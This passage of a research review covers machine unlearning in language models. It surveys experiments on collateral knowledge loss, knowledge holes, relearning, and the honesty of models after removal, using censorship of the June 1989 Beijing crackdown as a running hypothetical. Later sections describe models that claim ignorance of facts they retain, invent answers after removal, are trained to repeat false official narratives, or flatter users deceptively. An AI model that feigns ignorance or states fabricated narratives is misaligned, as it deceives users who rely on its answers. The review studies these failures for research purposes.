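They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using masking to remove its knowledge of biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. On the three neighbouring sciences, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the other, so it kept some of the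 knowledge that strict filtering removed. Masking took about 5 or 6 percent more computing.

In the relearning test, the researchers retrained each model on a mixture that included biology and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. The masked model and the strictly filtered one both took 350 steps, the other filtered model took 325, and a model treated with RMU took 50.

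These models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions. The method also has to start with pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that had already learned it. With the masking rule alone, the model still scored 68.4 percent on the hazardous-knowledge test after the researchers removed those parts, because the rule doesn't remove knowledge already stored in the original weights. Their own method moved more of the knowledge, but they still needed a further round of cleaning to remove the rest.

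Shilov and colleagues note that one training run yields two models, one with the subject and one without. They intend the full version for trusted biologists and the reduced one for everyone else. A company could use the same technique to remove knowledge of June 1989 from the model it sells in one country and sell the complete model in another, although nobody seems to have tried it on a political subject.

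### Whether any of the concepts was politically contested

None of the 18 concepts in PISCES and EMBER was chosen for being politically contested. Most are plainly uncontroversial, such as golf, baseball, Halloween and ancient Rome. Guns, cannabis, Nazism and the COVID-19 pandemic are closer to contested topics, and the origins of COVID are among the subjects that Chinese models censor.

But the questions avoided disputed matters. The instructions required each question to have one specific correct answer. One published example is a technical question about which subgenus the COVID virus belongs to. A model could lose every fact of this kind and still repeat a government's position on where the pandemic began. It could also retain these facts without having learned that the origin is disputed.

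The results for guns come closest to a warning about removing political concepts. Removing guns from Gemma with PISCES lowered its MMLU score by 15 percent, the largest loss for any of the 11 concepts, and its accuracy on similar subjects by more than a third. It also required editing 17 features, the most for any concept, compared with four for ancient Rome. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that MMLU scores tended to be lower when more features were edited, though 11 concepts are too few to establish a rule. Removing systemic racism might well require editing even more features, because the concept is relevant to law, history, housing and medicine.

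Yadav and colleagues erased politics as a whole from two American models to study refusals, but they did not check what the models forgot. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their methods to suppress legitimate knowledge, as do Suslik and colleagues.

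## Why related knowledge is lost

Removing knowledge of guns from Gemma damaged its knowledge of similar subjects much more than removing knowledge of golf did. The usual explanation for such losses is entanglement, meaning that the subjects share internal structure, such as directions in the hidden states or the weights that process those states. A weight that helps a model complete a sentence about the June 1989 crackdown probably also helps with sentences about martial law, student movements and Communist Party leaders, so changing it to remove knowledge of the crackdown affects those subjects too.

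With gradient ascent, a short calculation shows how the damage spreads. One step of size η changes the loss on some other text r by approximately

ΔL_r ≈ η ∇L_r · ∇L_forget.

The dot product is large when both texts depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when the gradients are perpendicular. Suppose both gradients have length one and a step raises the loss on the forget set by 0.1. The loss then rises by about 0.08 on a text whose gradient has a cosine of 0.8 with the forget set's gradient, and by about 0.005 on a text with a cosine of 0.05.

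The approximation holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) derives related results for gradient ascent and for methods that train on random labels. In its image classification tests, the damage was concentrated on examples close to the forget set.

### A controlled test

Researchers had long assumed that entanglement makes unlearning harder, but they had tested this only indirectly. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), for example, tested unlearning methods on forget and retain sets with different degrees of entanglement. Every method did worse when the sets were more entangled. But the forget set also changed from test to test, and some material may be harder to forget for other reasons.

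In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data the same and changed the model. They trained six models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, where biology made up about 3.7 percent of the text. They used selective gradient masking to separate biology from the rest, but did not delete the weights reserved for biology afterwards. One model had no masking, and the others had it for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training.

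The researchers then checked the separation by comparing the final hidden states for biology articles with those for other articles. One of their three measures compares the spread within each group with the distance between the groups. Separation increased with masking on all three measures, most sharply between 40 and 60 percent.

Next, they removed biology from every model with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially for words the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third method is RMU.

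The table compares the models at the point where their loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, so the probability of the correct next token had typically fallen to about two thirds of its former value. By then, the unmasked model had lost more related knowledge than the most separated ones.

| Method | Unrelated subjects | Medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
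| Weight divergence regularization | about 1.3 times, within the margin of error | same order, within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

The weighted gradient ascent result is the clearest. RMU's factor of four applies to very small losses, about a hundredth of those from weight divergence regularization, and the model with 20 percent masking did about as well as the most separated models.

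The model lost more knowledge of subjects close to biology than of distant ones. Closeness is one likely reason, but the retain set also contained no articles on medicine, chemistry or earth science, so nothing in the unlearning protected knowledge of those subjects. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

All six models learned from the same text and went through the same unlearning, so the differences can't come from an easier forget set or a gentler method. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could still come from something else the masking changed. Location is an obvious candidate, because masking trains biology into one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer, and knowledge that is stored in one place may be easier to remove even if it shares structure with other subjects.

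The six models also fell into two groups, with a gap between 40 and 60 percent masking, so the results compare two kinds of model more than they show a smooth relationship. The models were very small, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions. Even so, this is the best evidence so far that entanglement is a cause of collateral damage, at least for biology.

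### Damage near the forget set

Larger models show the same pattern, though only as a correlation. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) built 100 forget sets from Wikipedia, ten on each of ten topics, and removed each one separately from two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured the damage with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

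For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, they also asked multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity after / before | Fall in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 9.3 |
| Same topic, outside the forget set | 3.49 | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 2.9 |

Average perplexity followed this order for both models and all three unlearning methods. But answers about passages on the same topic were only slightly worse than answers about passages on other topics. Gradient ascent without a retain set is also unusually destructive. The other two methods raised perplexity by at most 65 percent, even on the forget set.

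In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning changed answers the model should have kept, especially when the questions were closer to the forget set in the model's hidden states. When they trained more often on the closest retained examples, the retention score rose from 61.6 to 67.7 in one version of their method and from 65.3 to 71.1 in another, with almost no effect on forgetting. A developer can therefore prevent some of the damage by identifying these examples in advance and training on them more often.

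Removing a concept from an image generator can also damage related concepts. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, thorough removal causes at least a minimum amount of damage, set by how much the concept overlaps with its neighbours. None of the 13 methods they tested both removed a concept reliably and preserved its neighbours. One method that almost entirely removed horses also damaged the model's pictures of donkeys.

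### Which forgotten facts survive

Entanglement inside the forget set has a less predictable effect. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, removed Harry Potter and, separately, facts about US senators from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. They drew a network for each subject, linking people and things that appear together in the source text, and scored each question by

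E = Σ f(n) × 0.85^d(n),

where f(n) is how often the question mentions item n, and d(n) is the number of links between n and the nearest of the subject's central figures. A question that mentions one central figure and one person two links away scores 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72. This measures connections in the text, whereas Wybitul and colleagues measured overlap in the hidden states.

| Model | Correlation between E and correct recall |
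|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After training on generic answers | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often. Training on generic answers weakened this relationship, but gradient ascent reversed it. Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those weights repeatedly. This fits the calculation above, since such a fact would have a positive dot product with many of the texts that the training makes less likely. After gradient ascent, models were also more likely to fabricate answers to questions about well-connected facts.

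The correlations are weak. Even −0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in recall. To test for a causal effect, the researchers rewrote low-scoring questions to name more people and things, for example by replacing "the legislation" with the name of the bill. Recall rose from 11 to 69 percent in the models trained on generic answers and fell from 13 to 4 percent in those treated with gradient ascent. The extra clues in the questions could explain the rise, but probably not the fall. Because the experiment changed only the questions and not the models' stored knowledge, it doesn't show that a fact's own connections determine whether it survives.

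### Knowledge holes

Standard tests can miss much of the damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) define a knowledge hole as a harmless question, with an answer outside the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They took keywords from harmful texts and wrote harmless questions around them. If a text explained how to mix a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or garbled reply.

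| Method | Harmless questions graded 1 (%) | MMLU, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, with limits on other changes | 75.2 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| Gradient ascent with random answers (LLMU) | 38.5 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| Preference training against the forget set | 31.7 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU, on biology | 45.7 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

None of the original models' answers to these questions received a 1, so a company that checked only MMLU would miss nearly all of this damage. Ko and colleagues also trained another model to find questions on wider subjects that the unlearned models would fail. The unlearned models received a 1 on between 82 and 99 percent of the questions it found. These figures show that such holes exist, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one, because the search kept only questions that had produced failures.

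The gaps were difficult to fix. When the researchers retrained an unlearned model on the failed questions, its answers improved but some harmful content came back. When they added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, the share of keyword questions graded 1 fell from 38.5 to 8.1 percent, then rose to 65.2 percent in the next round.

A model with a knowledge hole may still retain the missing fact. After RMU, one model could not give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. RMU scrambles the hidden states for text that resembles the forget set, so the question itself may have triggered the failure while the knowledge stayed in the weights. RMU models recover quickly in relearning tests, which supports this reading.

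Work on models that handle both images and text also suggests that some knowledge holes are tied to wording more than to facts. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used harmless tasks that repeated neutral patterns from the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B". RMU cut answer quality on these tasks by more than 79 percent, although general test scores fell only modestly.

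### Lost facts and broken chains

A model can also fail on a related question because it lacks one of the facts needed to work out the answer. Naming the birthplace of Tesla's chief executive requires two facts, who runs Tesla and where that person was born. If unlearning removes only the first, the model may retain the second but be unable to use it to answer the question.

In practice, a model can often still answer questions that depend on a removed fact. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) removed single facts from Llama-3.1-8B and then asked it multi-step questions that depended on them. With one method, accuracy fell from 99.2 to 66.8 percent on the removed facts, but only from 98.1 to 90.0 percent on the multi-step questions. On multi-step questions that did not involve a removed fact, it fell from 98.3 to 95.4 percent. The model may have kept enough of the removed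 fact to use it, or it may have learned the final answer directly.

Conversely, a model can work out a removed fact from the facts around it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught models about invented families. A model that has forgotten who a woman's child is can still deduce it if it knows who her husband is and who the child's father is. The four unlearning methods they tested either failed to make a single fact impossible to deduce or also removed more than 20 percent of the unrelated facts.

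Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured this trade-off in much larger models. They removed 100 facts about Harry Potter from Google's Gemma4-31B in three ways. The table shows the results with one unlearning method, which also trains on a retain set. The inference score runs from 0 (the model could still deduce the facts as easily as before) to 1 (every known way to deduce them is blocked).

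| What they removed | Inference score | Same answers on nearby facts (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 facts alone | 0.39 | 92.6 | 76.2 |
| The facts and everything that supports them | 1.00 | 19.6 | 74.8 |
| The facts and the cheapest set of supports that breaks every route found | 0.58 | 84.4 | 75.8 |

The fall to 19.6 percent is collateral damage, because the nearby facts did not include the targets or their supports. The amount of damage depends heavily on the model and the method. The same procedure left 61.3 percent of the answers unchanged on Qwen3.5-27B, and a different method left 79 percent unchanged on Gemma. General knowledge barely changed in any of these cases.

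### A thought experiment on June 1989

Nobody seems to have removed the events of June 1989 from a model and tested what else it lost, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn a set of articles about the protests and killings in Beijing but wants it to keep all other Chinese and European history.

| Subject | Facts that the model might lose | Inference that needs the missing event |
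|---|---|---|
| Zhao Ziyang's fall | His visit to the students in the square in May 1989 | Why the Party removed him as general secretary |
| The European arms embargo | European leaders' declaration of it in Madrid in June 1989 | Why they stopped selling arms to China that month |
| Liu Xiaobo's biography | His hunger strike in the square and his detention until 1991 | Why he dedicated his Nobel Peace Prize to the dead of 1989 |

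The model would probably retain the outline of Zhao's career, because lists of Chinese leaders give his dates and name Jiang Zemin as his successor. It would be more likely to lose his visit to the square, since writers mostly describe it in accounts of the protests. If the model retained the fact that Zhao lost his post in 1989 but had no information about the protests, it might explain his fall with the story of Hu Yaobang, who lost the same post in 1987 after earlier student demonstrations. That answer would be false, even though the model had retained most of its information about Zhao.

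Knowledge of the embargo might reveal what was removed, because articles about it usually explain that it was a response to the killings. Keeping those articles in the retain set would teach the model the fact that unlearning was meant to remove. If a developer dropped them, the model could also lose its knowledge of the embargo and the later European debate about lifting it. A model that retained the embargo but not its cause might give the wrong cause, such as China's imposition of martial law in Tibet in March 1989.

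Liu's biography is different because June 1989 is part of it. Removing the hunger strike and the detention would leave a gap of about two years. Charter 08 and the prize came much later, but articles about them also describe arrests, dissidents and the Communist Party, so the model's hidden states for those articles may lie close to those for the forget set. Suppression could damage what the model knows about the charter and the prize, even though explaining the charter's demands doesn't require knowledge of 1989.

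An investigator could often distinguish a broken chain from a lost fact by including the missing event in the question. If the question includes the fact that the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, a model that still knows about the embargo should be able to explain it. Because this prompt makes the explanation easy to guess, the investigator should also ask for a detail the prompt doesn't imply, such as the city where European leaders met. If the model can't answer that, it has probably lost the fact. With RMU, the model might also fail because the words "Beijing" and "June 1989" trigger garbled text.

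Users could also deduce the removed event from Zhao's fall as general secretary, the imprisonment of the hunger striker Liu and Europe's arms embargo, because all three happened in the same month. The results of Wang, Niu and colleagues suggest that blocking such deductions would probably make the model lose more of the surrounding history than removing the event alone.

### Are contested concepts unusually entangled?

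One argument is that removing a contested concept puts more related knowledge at risk because such concepts are broad. A forget set on systemic racism would contain many facts about housing, prisons and schools that also matter elsewhere. People also often disagree about what a contested concept covers. They can agree on which articles are about golf, but a developer removing the topic of Taiwan's status would have to decide whether to include articles about passports, airline destination lists and the name of an Olympic team. A wider forget set puts more knowledge at risk, whether or not the model stores the concept in an unusual way.

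The losses from removing the concept of guns fit this argument, but this is only one concept. Qwen3-8B's Pearl Harbor answers are weak evidence for the argument because they came from pushing the model's hidden states very strongly.

One objection to this claim is that a subject can be broad without being controversial. Biology touches as many subjects as systemic racism does, and most of it is undisputed. Some contested subjects are also fairly narrow. The June 1989 crackdown has its own dates, places and names, which probably makes it easier to isolate than Chinese politics as a whole.

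Su and colleagues offer some evidence for this view. They trained simple statistical models to predict how much unlearning a given forget set would damage other knowledge. For Llama with gradient ascent, the predictions explained 75 to 82 percent of the variation on topics the statistical models had not been trained on. Measures of how the forget set related to the other text, such as closeness in meaning, predicted the damage better than the properties of either text alone. If this holds for politics, the risk in removing a contested concept comes mainly from how many closely related concepts it has, and controversy adds little. But the forget sets came from general Wikipedia topics, so the study did not test the effect of controversy itself.

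Nobody seems to have measured whether contested concepts are more entangled than others. The closest data come from Shah and colleagues, whose network for US senators averaged about 69 links per person or thing, compared with 55 in their Harry Potter network. The difference may come from the sources, since the senators' network is based on Wikipedia articles and the Harry Potter network on chapters of the novels. The questions about senators also covered matters of public record, such as votes and committee seats, which few people dispute.

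A proper test would pair contested concepts with uncontested ones that appear about as often in the training data and relate to about as many subjects. Researchers could then measure how much each concept's hidden states overlap with those of related concepts, remove each concept to the same degree, and compare how much related knowledge the model loses. Without that matching, the test might show only that broad concepts are harder to remove than narrow ones.

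## Refusal training and removal compared for honesty

Most unlearning experiments stop once a model can no longer answer the test questions. But people will keep asking about the subject, and the model has to reply. It can say "I don't know" or make up a story whether or not it has kept the facts about June 1989. To judge a method's effect on honesty, we need to know both what the model still knows and what it says.

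*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. It tested nine unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, using the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark. Some methods trained the model to decline such questions. Others used gradient ascent or, like RMU, scrambled the model's hidden states for biology text.

### How the study measured honesty

The researchers first measured accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing among the four options scores about 25 percent. They then put about 1,200 of the questions to the model without options, and a program flagged replies as refusals if they contained phrases such as "I don't know" or "unable to answer". According to GPT-4.1-mini, which checked 4,000 replies, the program found 91 percent of the refusals, and 12 percent of the replies it flagged were not refusals.

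Whenever the model declined, the researchers asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know. If R is the share of questions it declined at first and C is the share of those refusals it stood by, the share it declined twice is

R₂ = R × C.

This measure is somewhat noisy, because the model had to reply "Yes" or "No", and "No" can mean "No, I don't know".

The last test added "I don't know" as a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions. As a control, the researchers replaced it with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California". A model that recognises its own ignorance should choose "I don't know" often and the sentence about California rarely.

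The control showed that one gradient ascent method's apparent success was false. After training with this method, the second model chose "I don't know" for 71.0 percent of the questions, but it also chose the sentence about California for 71.1 percent. (The paper's setup names this model as Llama-3-8B, but its appendix also calls it Qwen3-8B.) On Zephyr, the same method's rates fell to 19 and 18 percent when the researchers shuffled the options, close to the 20 percent expected from chance. The training had taught the model to avoid the four real answers, which left only the last option. It also reduced the number of general knowledge questions Zephyr answered correctly from 1,591 to 53.

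### Declining with the knowledge intact

Refusal training hardly changed the second model's knowledge, with multiple-choice accuracy at 71.1 percent before training and 70.7 percent after. But the model's refusal rate on open questions rose from 6 percent to 15 percent, and it maintained only 35 percent of those refusals when asked again.

A rough calculation shows how many of these refusals concerned things the model knew. Suppose that it knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options for the rest. Its accuracy is then

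A = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4A − 1)/3.

With A = 0.707, k is about 0.61. If the model declined known and unknown questions at the same rate, about three in five of its refusals would have been on questions it could answer.

Whether those refusals were lies depends on their wording, which the refusal rate doesn't measure. The program treats "I can't answer" and "I don't know" alike, but only the second is a claim about knowledge. Gu and colleagues describe refusal training as teaching the model to answer "I don't know", and they call the result deceptive. But the examples in their appendix include "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which doesn't claim ignorance. A model that gives this response while knowing the answer may be withholding information without lying about what it knows.

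Other work also finds that teaching a model to decline leaves much of its knowledge in place. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) used the same kind of refusal training on questions about invented authors. On the hardest test, refusal training alone had a forgetting score of 61, while refusal training combined with removal scored above 80. Casademunt and colleagues provided direct evidence for politics by recovering most of the facts that Chinese models had withheld or denied.

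### Inventing an answer after removal

RMU reduced Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions to near chance, but the treated model declined only 1.36 percent of the open questions, slightly fewer than the original model. The table shows the results for Zephyr in percent. BLUR is a variant of RMU designed to better protect other knowledge, and ReVa is the researchers' own method.

| Treatment | Declined at first | Declined twice |
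|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 |
| BLUR | 8.76 | 6.64 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41 | 26.17 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31 | 63.00 |

When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because it caused heart problems, the RMU model made up a description of the drug. A gradient ascent model produced repeated symbols, which are useless but which nobody would mistake for medical information.

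It is not surprising that the chatbot invents answers, because RMU's training objective covers only the hidden states and doesn't specify how to reply. Post-training has already taught the chatbot to answer questions fluently, and it keeps doing so with less knowledge to draw on. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about methods that lower the probability of particular answers. These methods don't control which other outputs become more likely, so the model may produce nonsense or a plausible falsehood instead.

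Such answers may not always come from real ignorance, though. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, found that models trained to refuse geography questions, and others edited with RMU, could often still recognise the true answer among several candidates. An RMU model may therefore state a falsehood while part of the fact remains in its weights. It is hard to tell from a multiple-choice score whether the model still represents the fact as true in any sense that matters for honesty.

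### Teaching a model to admit the gap

One remedy is to remove the knowledge and then train the model to say that it lacks it. This approach, using RMU followed by refusal training, produced the second-highest rate of initial refusals in the table, but the model abandoned nearly three in five of them after one follow-up question. Gu and colleagues think refusal training links certain trigger words to a stock reply, so the refusal fails when the wording changes.

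ReVa works on the hidden states instead. The researchers start with an RMU model and ask it 20 questions that it could not possibly answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain. A system prompt tells the model to admit when it doesn't know. Just before each reply begins, they record the hidden states, and they average these over the 20 questions to get a vector r for each layer. Then they train the model on biology text with RMU's objective, but put r in place of the random direction, so that its first term becomes

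‖h(x_f) − c·r‖².

This method makes the model's hidden states for biology text resemble those for an unanswerable question. It worked best at layer 18 of Zephyr's 32 layers. Training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for refusal training, and the model's general knowledge hardly changed.

After ReVa, Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions was 30.6 percent. By the formula above, it knew only about 7 percent of the answers, so most of its claims of ignorance were probably true. But it declined 61 percent of the open questions and answered the other 39 percent. Even if those included every question it knew, it would have answered roughly a third of all the questions without knowing the answer.

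ReVa also fails in three more specific ways:

- Its refusals wear off. In a longer test with reworded follow-up questions, the share of questions the model declined fell from 64 percent in the first round to 52, 41, 32 and finally 25 percent. It lost about a fifth of its remaining refusals each time.
- The admission doesn't carry over to multiple choice. The ReVa model chose "I don't know" for 3 percent of the questions in one of the paper's tables (7 percent in another) and the irrelevant sentence for about 3 percent.
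- Without RMU first, ReVa does almost nothing. The model declined 2.4 percent of the questions and kept its original accuracy.

The multiple-choice result suggests that ReVa doesn't give the model a general ability to detect what it has forgotten. It seems to attach the "I don't know" state to open questions about biology, and the replies are mostly true because RMU was applied first. If a developer successfully attached the same state to a subject the model still knew, the model's "I don't know" replies would be false. The honesty of a reply therefore depends on whether the developer properly removed the knowledge, which a user can't check from the reply.

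BLUR combined with ReVa did much better on the second question, keeping 98 percent of its first refusals. Gu and colleagues report the five-round test only for ReVa and don't say whether BLUR was applied first, so it is unclear whether the combination would keep refusing over more rounds.

### Training both parts together

In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) call the goal "honest ignorance", meaning that the model has lost the knowledge and responds that it doesn't know. Their method lowers the probability of the words that contain the answer and uses the responses of a copy of the model, instructed to admit ignorance, as examples of what to output instead. They tested it on models that handle both images and text, using facts about invented people.

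Each part was left out in turn to see what it contributes. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which originally answered 61.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. "Forced choice" means the model had to pick an answer and could not refuse.

| Version | Correct (%) | Correct, forced choice (%) | Quality of admission (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.0 | 15.8 | 4.42 |
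| Without the part that targets the answer | 42.5 | 50.0 | 4.10 |
| Without the part that teaches admission | 53.3 | 58.3 | 1.09 |

When training leaves out the part that targets the answer, the model admits ignorance well but can still pick the correct answer to half the questions, which is the feigned ignorance also found in biology. Without the part that teaches admission, the model hardly forgets and rarely admits ignorance, so lowering the probability of an answer was a weak form of removal here.

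The full method's forced-choice score of 15.8 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which could mean that the model retained the right answers but consistently ranked them last. Anyone could then recover them by picking the lowest-ranked option. Chen and colleagues tested for this and found the correct answer spread over all four ranks. The best simple rule for finding it succeeded 30 percent of the time, which they could not distinguish from chance. On a separate test split, however, the model still answered 40 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 61 percent before.

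The researchers had also taught the models about these invented people shortly before removing the facts. A real event appears in thousands of training documents, so knowledge of it is probably harder to remove.

Yang and colleagues try to tie the refusal to what the model knows at the moment of answering. They compute a quantity called free energy from the scores z that the model gives to every possible next token:

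E = −T log Σ exp(z/T),

where T is a constant. A low value suggests that the model has a confident answer, and a high value suggests that it is choosing words almost at random. Their method trains the model to have high energy on forgotten subjects and declines when the energy passes a threshold. This resembles self-knowledge more closely than a stock reply does. But since training sets the energy directly, a high value may show that the training worked and not that the fact has gone.

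### Filling the gap with a false account

A developer can also train the model to give a substitute answer, such as an official narrative that denies the shootings of June 1989. Several unlearning methods do this by replacing facts with invented ones. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such methods with refusal training and with methods that only make the model less likely to state the facts. They removed knowledge of real public figures from two models and then tested the models on HaluEval, a benchmark that measures fabrication and is unrelated to those people. The table shows the percentage of HaluEval items on which the models did not hallucinate.

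| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 81.9 |
| Making the facts less likely (two methods) | 65.7 to 66.2 | 77.2 to 79.5 |
| Refusals (two methods) | 85.1 to 91.8 | 71.5 to 76.4 |
| False replacements (three methods) | 38.2 to 45.4 | 33.5 to 70.6 |

All three replacement methods made both models hallucinate more on unrelated questions, with an increase of 25 to 33 percentage points for Llama. Ye and colleagues infer that the models learned to fabricate in general. Llama's apparent improvement after refusal training may simply reflect more frequent refusals, which the benchmark seems to reward.

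The replacement methods also damaged more of the knowledge the models were supposed to keep. Ye and colleagues divide the loss of accuracy on the retained facts by the loss on the forgotten ones. For Llama, this ratio was 0.28 with gradient ascent and 1.30 with the worst replacement method, which means that method reduced accuracy more on the facts the model was supposed to keep than on those it was supposed to forget.

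Part of the reason is that the invented facts contradicted one another. One training passage might give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another might give it as London, so they push the weights in different directions. When the researchers made all the false facts about a person consistent, the model forgot more of the true ones without further damage elsewhere. A government's account of an event is usually consistent, so training on it might cause less of this damage. It is less clear that consistency would prevent the hallucinations, because the model would still learn to state things that contradict what it has already learned.

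This is closer to the missing experiment on political denial than the research on bad medical advice is, because the models learned false statements about real people and then fabricated more elsewhere. But training on official narratives may cause less fabrication elsewhere, because a model could attribute them to a government spokesman, whereas there is no such speaker for a false claim about Stephen King's birthplace.

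A study of another replacement found much milder effects. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B with an existing version trained to replace its knowledge of Harry Potter with plausible alternatives. One language model compared the two versions' replies to the same prompts and proposed a description of how they differed. Another then used the description to predict which version had written each of a set of new replies. The researchers kept a description only if these predictions were better than chance after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

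| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Descriptions that passed (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD, mostly completions about people and things | 50 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | 15 | 0.67 |
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 0 |

On BOLD, the altered model more often left blanks, gave people the wrong occupation or made up vague stories. These effects were small. The best description had an AUC of 0.64, meaning the second language model ranked a random pair of replies correctly 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

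Taken with Ye and colleagues' results, this suggests that false replacements don't always do serious harm elsewhere. Harry Potter is a single fictional subject, while Ye and colleagues altered facts about real people. The measurements also differ. The comparison of replies measures differences in a model's typical behaviour, so it can miss serious but rare errors. TruthfulQA detected almost nothing while BOLD detected some factual damage, so a developer who ran only a standard truthfulness test would have missed the harm.

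### Two different faults

Refusal training tends to leave a model's knowledge intact but make it feign ignorance, while removal tends to erase the knowledge and lead the model to invent answers that hide the gap. It is hard to say which is worse, because the two methods fail differently.

Feigned ignorance is more clearly dishonest, since the model has the fact and denies having it. A made-up answer from a model with no belief either way is harder to classify, but Gu and colleagues count both as dishonest because their definition covers any made-up answer on the forgotten subject.

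For truthfulness the order is reversed, and refusal training does better than removal. A model trained to refuse may falsely say "I don't know", which misleads the user about the model but not about Beijing in 1989. The user can see that an answer is missing and look elsewhere. If removal leads a model to invent an account, the user has no reason to check it and may repeat it.

The two methods also differ when the user asks again. If the facts are intact, repeating the question may bring them out. The refusal-trained model in biology maintained barely a third of its refusals, though Gu and colleagues didn't measure how often it then gave the right answer. If removal succeeded, the model can only invent another answer unless the user or a search tool supplies the facts. Suppose a student asks both kinds of model who lost office for opposing the 1989 crackdown. The refusal-trained model might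 decline at first and later name Zhao Ziyang. The model whose knowledge was removed might name Hu Yaobang one day and Li Peng the next, and the student would notice that something was wrong only by asking twice.

If removal is incomplete, a model can have both faults at once. It may retain enough of the fact to recognise it and still invent an answer. This is worse than either fault alone, because the answer is false and the model may be able to detect the error.

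### Refusals that name the restriction

A model can also say that a rule or its developer prevents it from discussing June 1989. If this is the real reason, the reply avoids both feigned ignorance and invention, and the developer doesn't have to remove any knowledge from the model.

An open refusal also remains honest if the user persists and gets the correct answer. A model that first said "I'm not allowed to discuss that" has broken a rule by answering, but its first reply was still true, whereas "I don't know" would have been false.

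*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models give for refusing and found that only 6 percent of refusals cited a policy and 1 percent cited inability. Most models gave ethical reasons, and some older ones usually gave none. An ethical reason would be a poor explanation for a refusal required by a political mandate, because it would imply that the user was wrong to ask about an event when the real obstacle was a regulation.

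Many refusals also use the word "can't", which can mean either that the model is unable to answer or that it isn't allowed to. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates refusals that claim inability from those that rest on the law or the operator's instructions. The OpenAI specification quoted in *SpecEval* (2025) recommended a short apology and a phrase such as "I can't help with that", with no commentary on the assistant itself. This keeps the model from lecturing people, but they can't tell whether it lacks the information or is withholding it.

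Some evidence suggests that developers can train a model to stop lying without making it disclose everything. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, worked with models that could answer correctly but affirmed a user's mistake when the system prompt instructed them to please the user. They first trained the model QwQ-32B to answer as it would without that prompt. Its deceptive answers fell from 67 to 0.7 percent, but it kept only 2 of 30 harmless secrets, down from 27. It also followed 75 percent of the harmless instructions in its system prompt, down from 94 percent, so the training seems to have made it less responsive to the system prompt in general.

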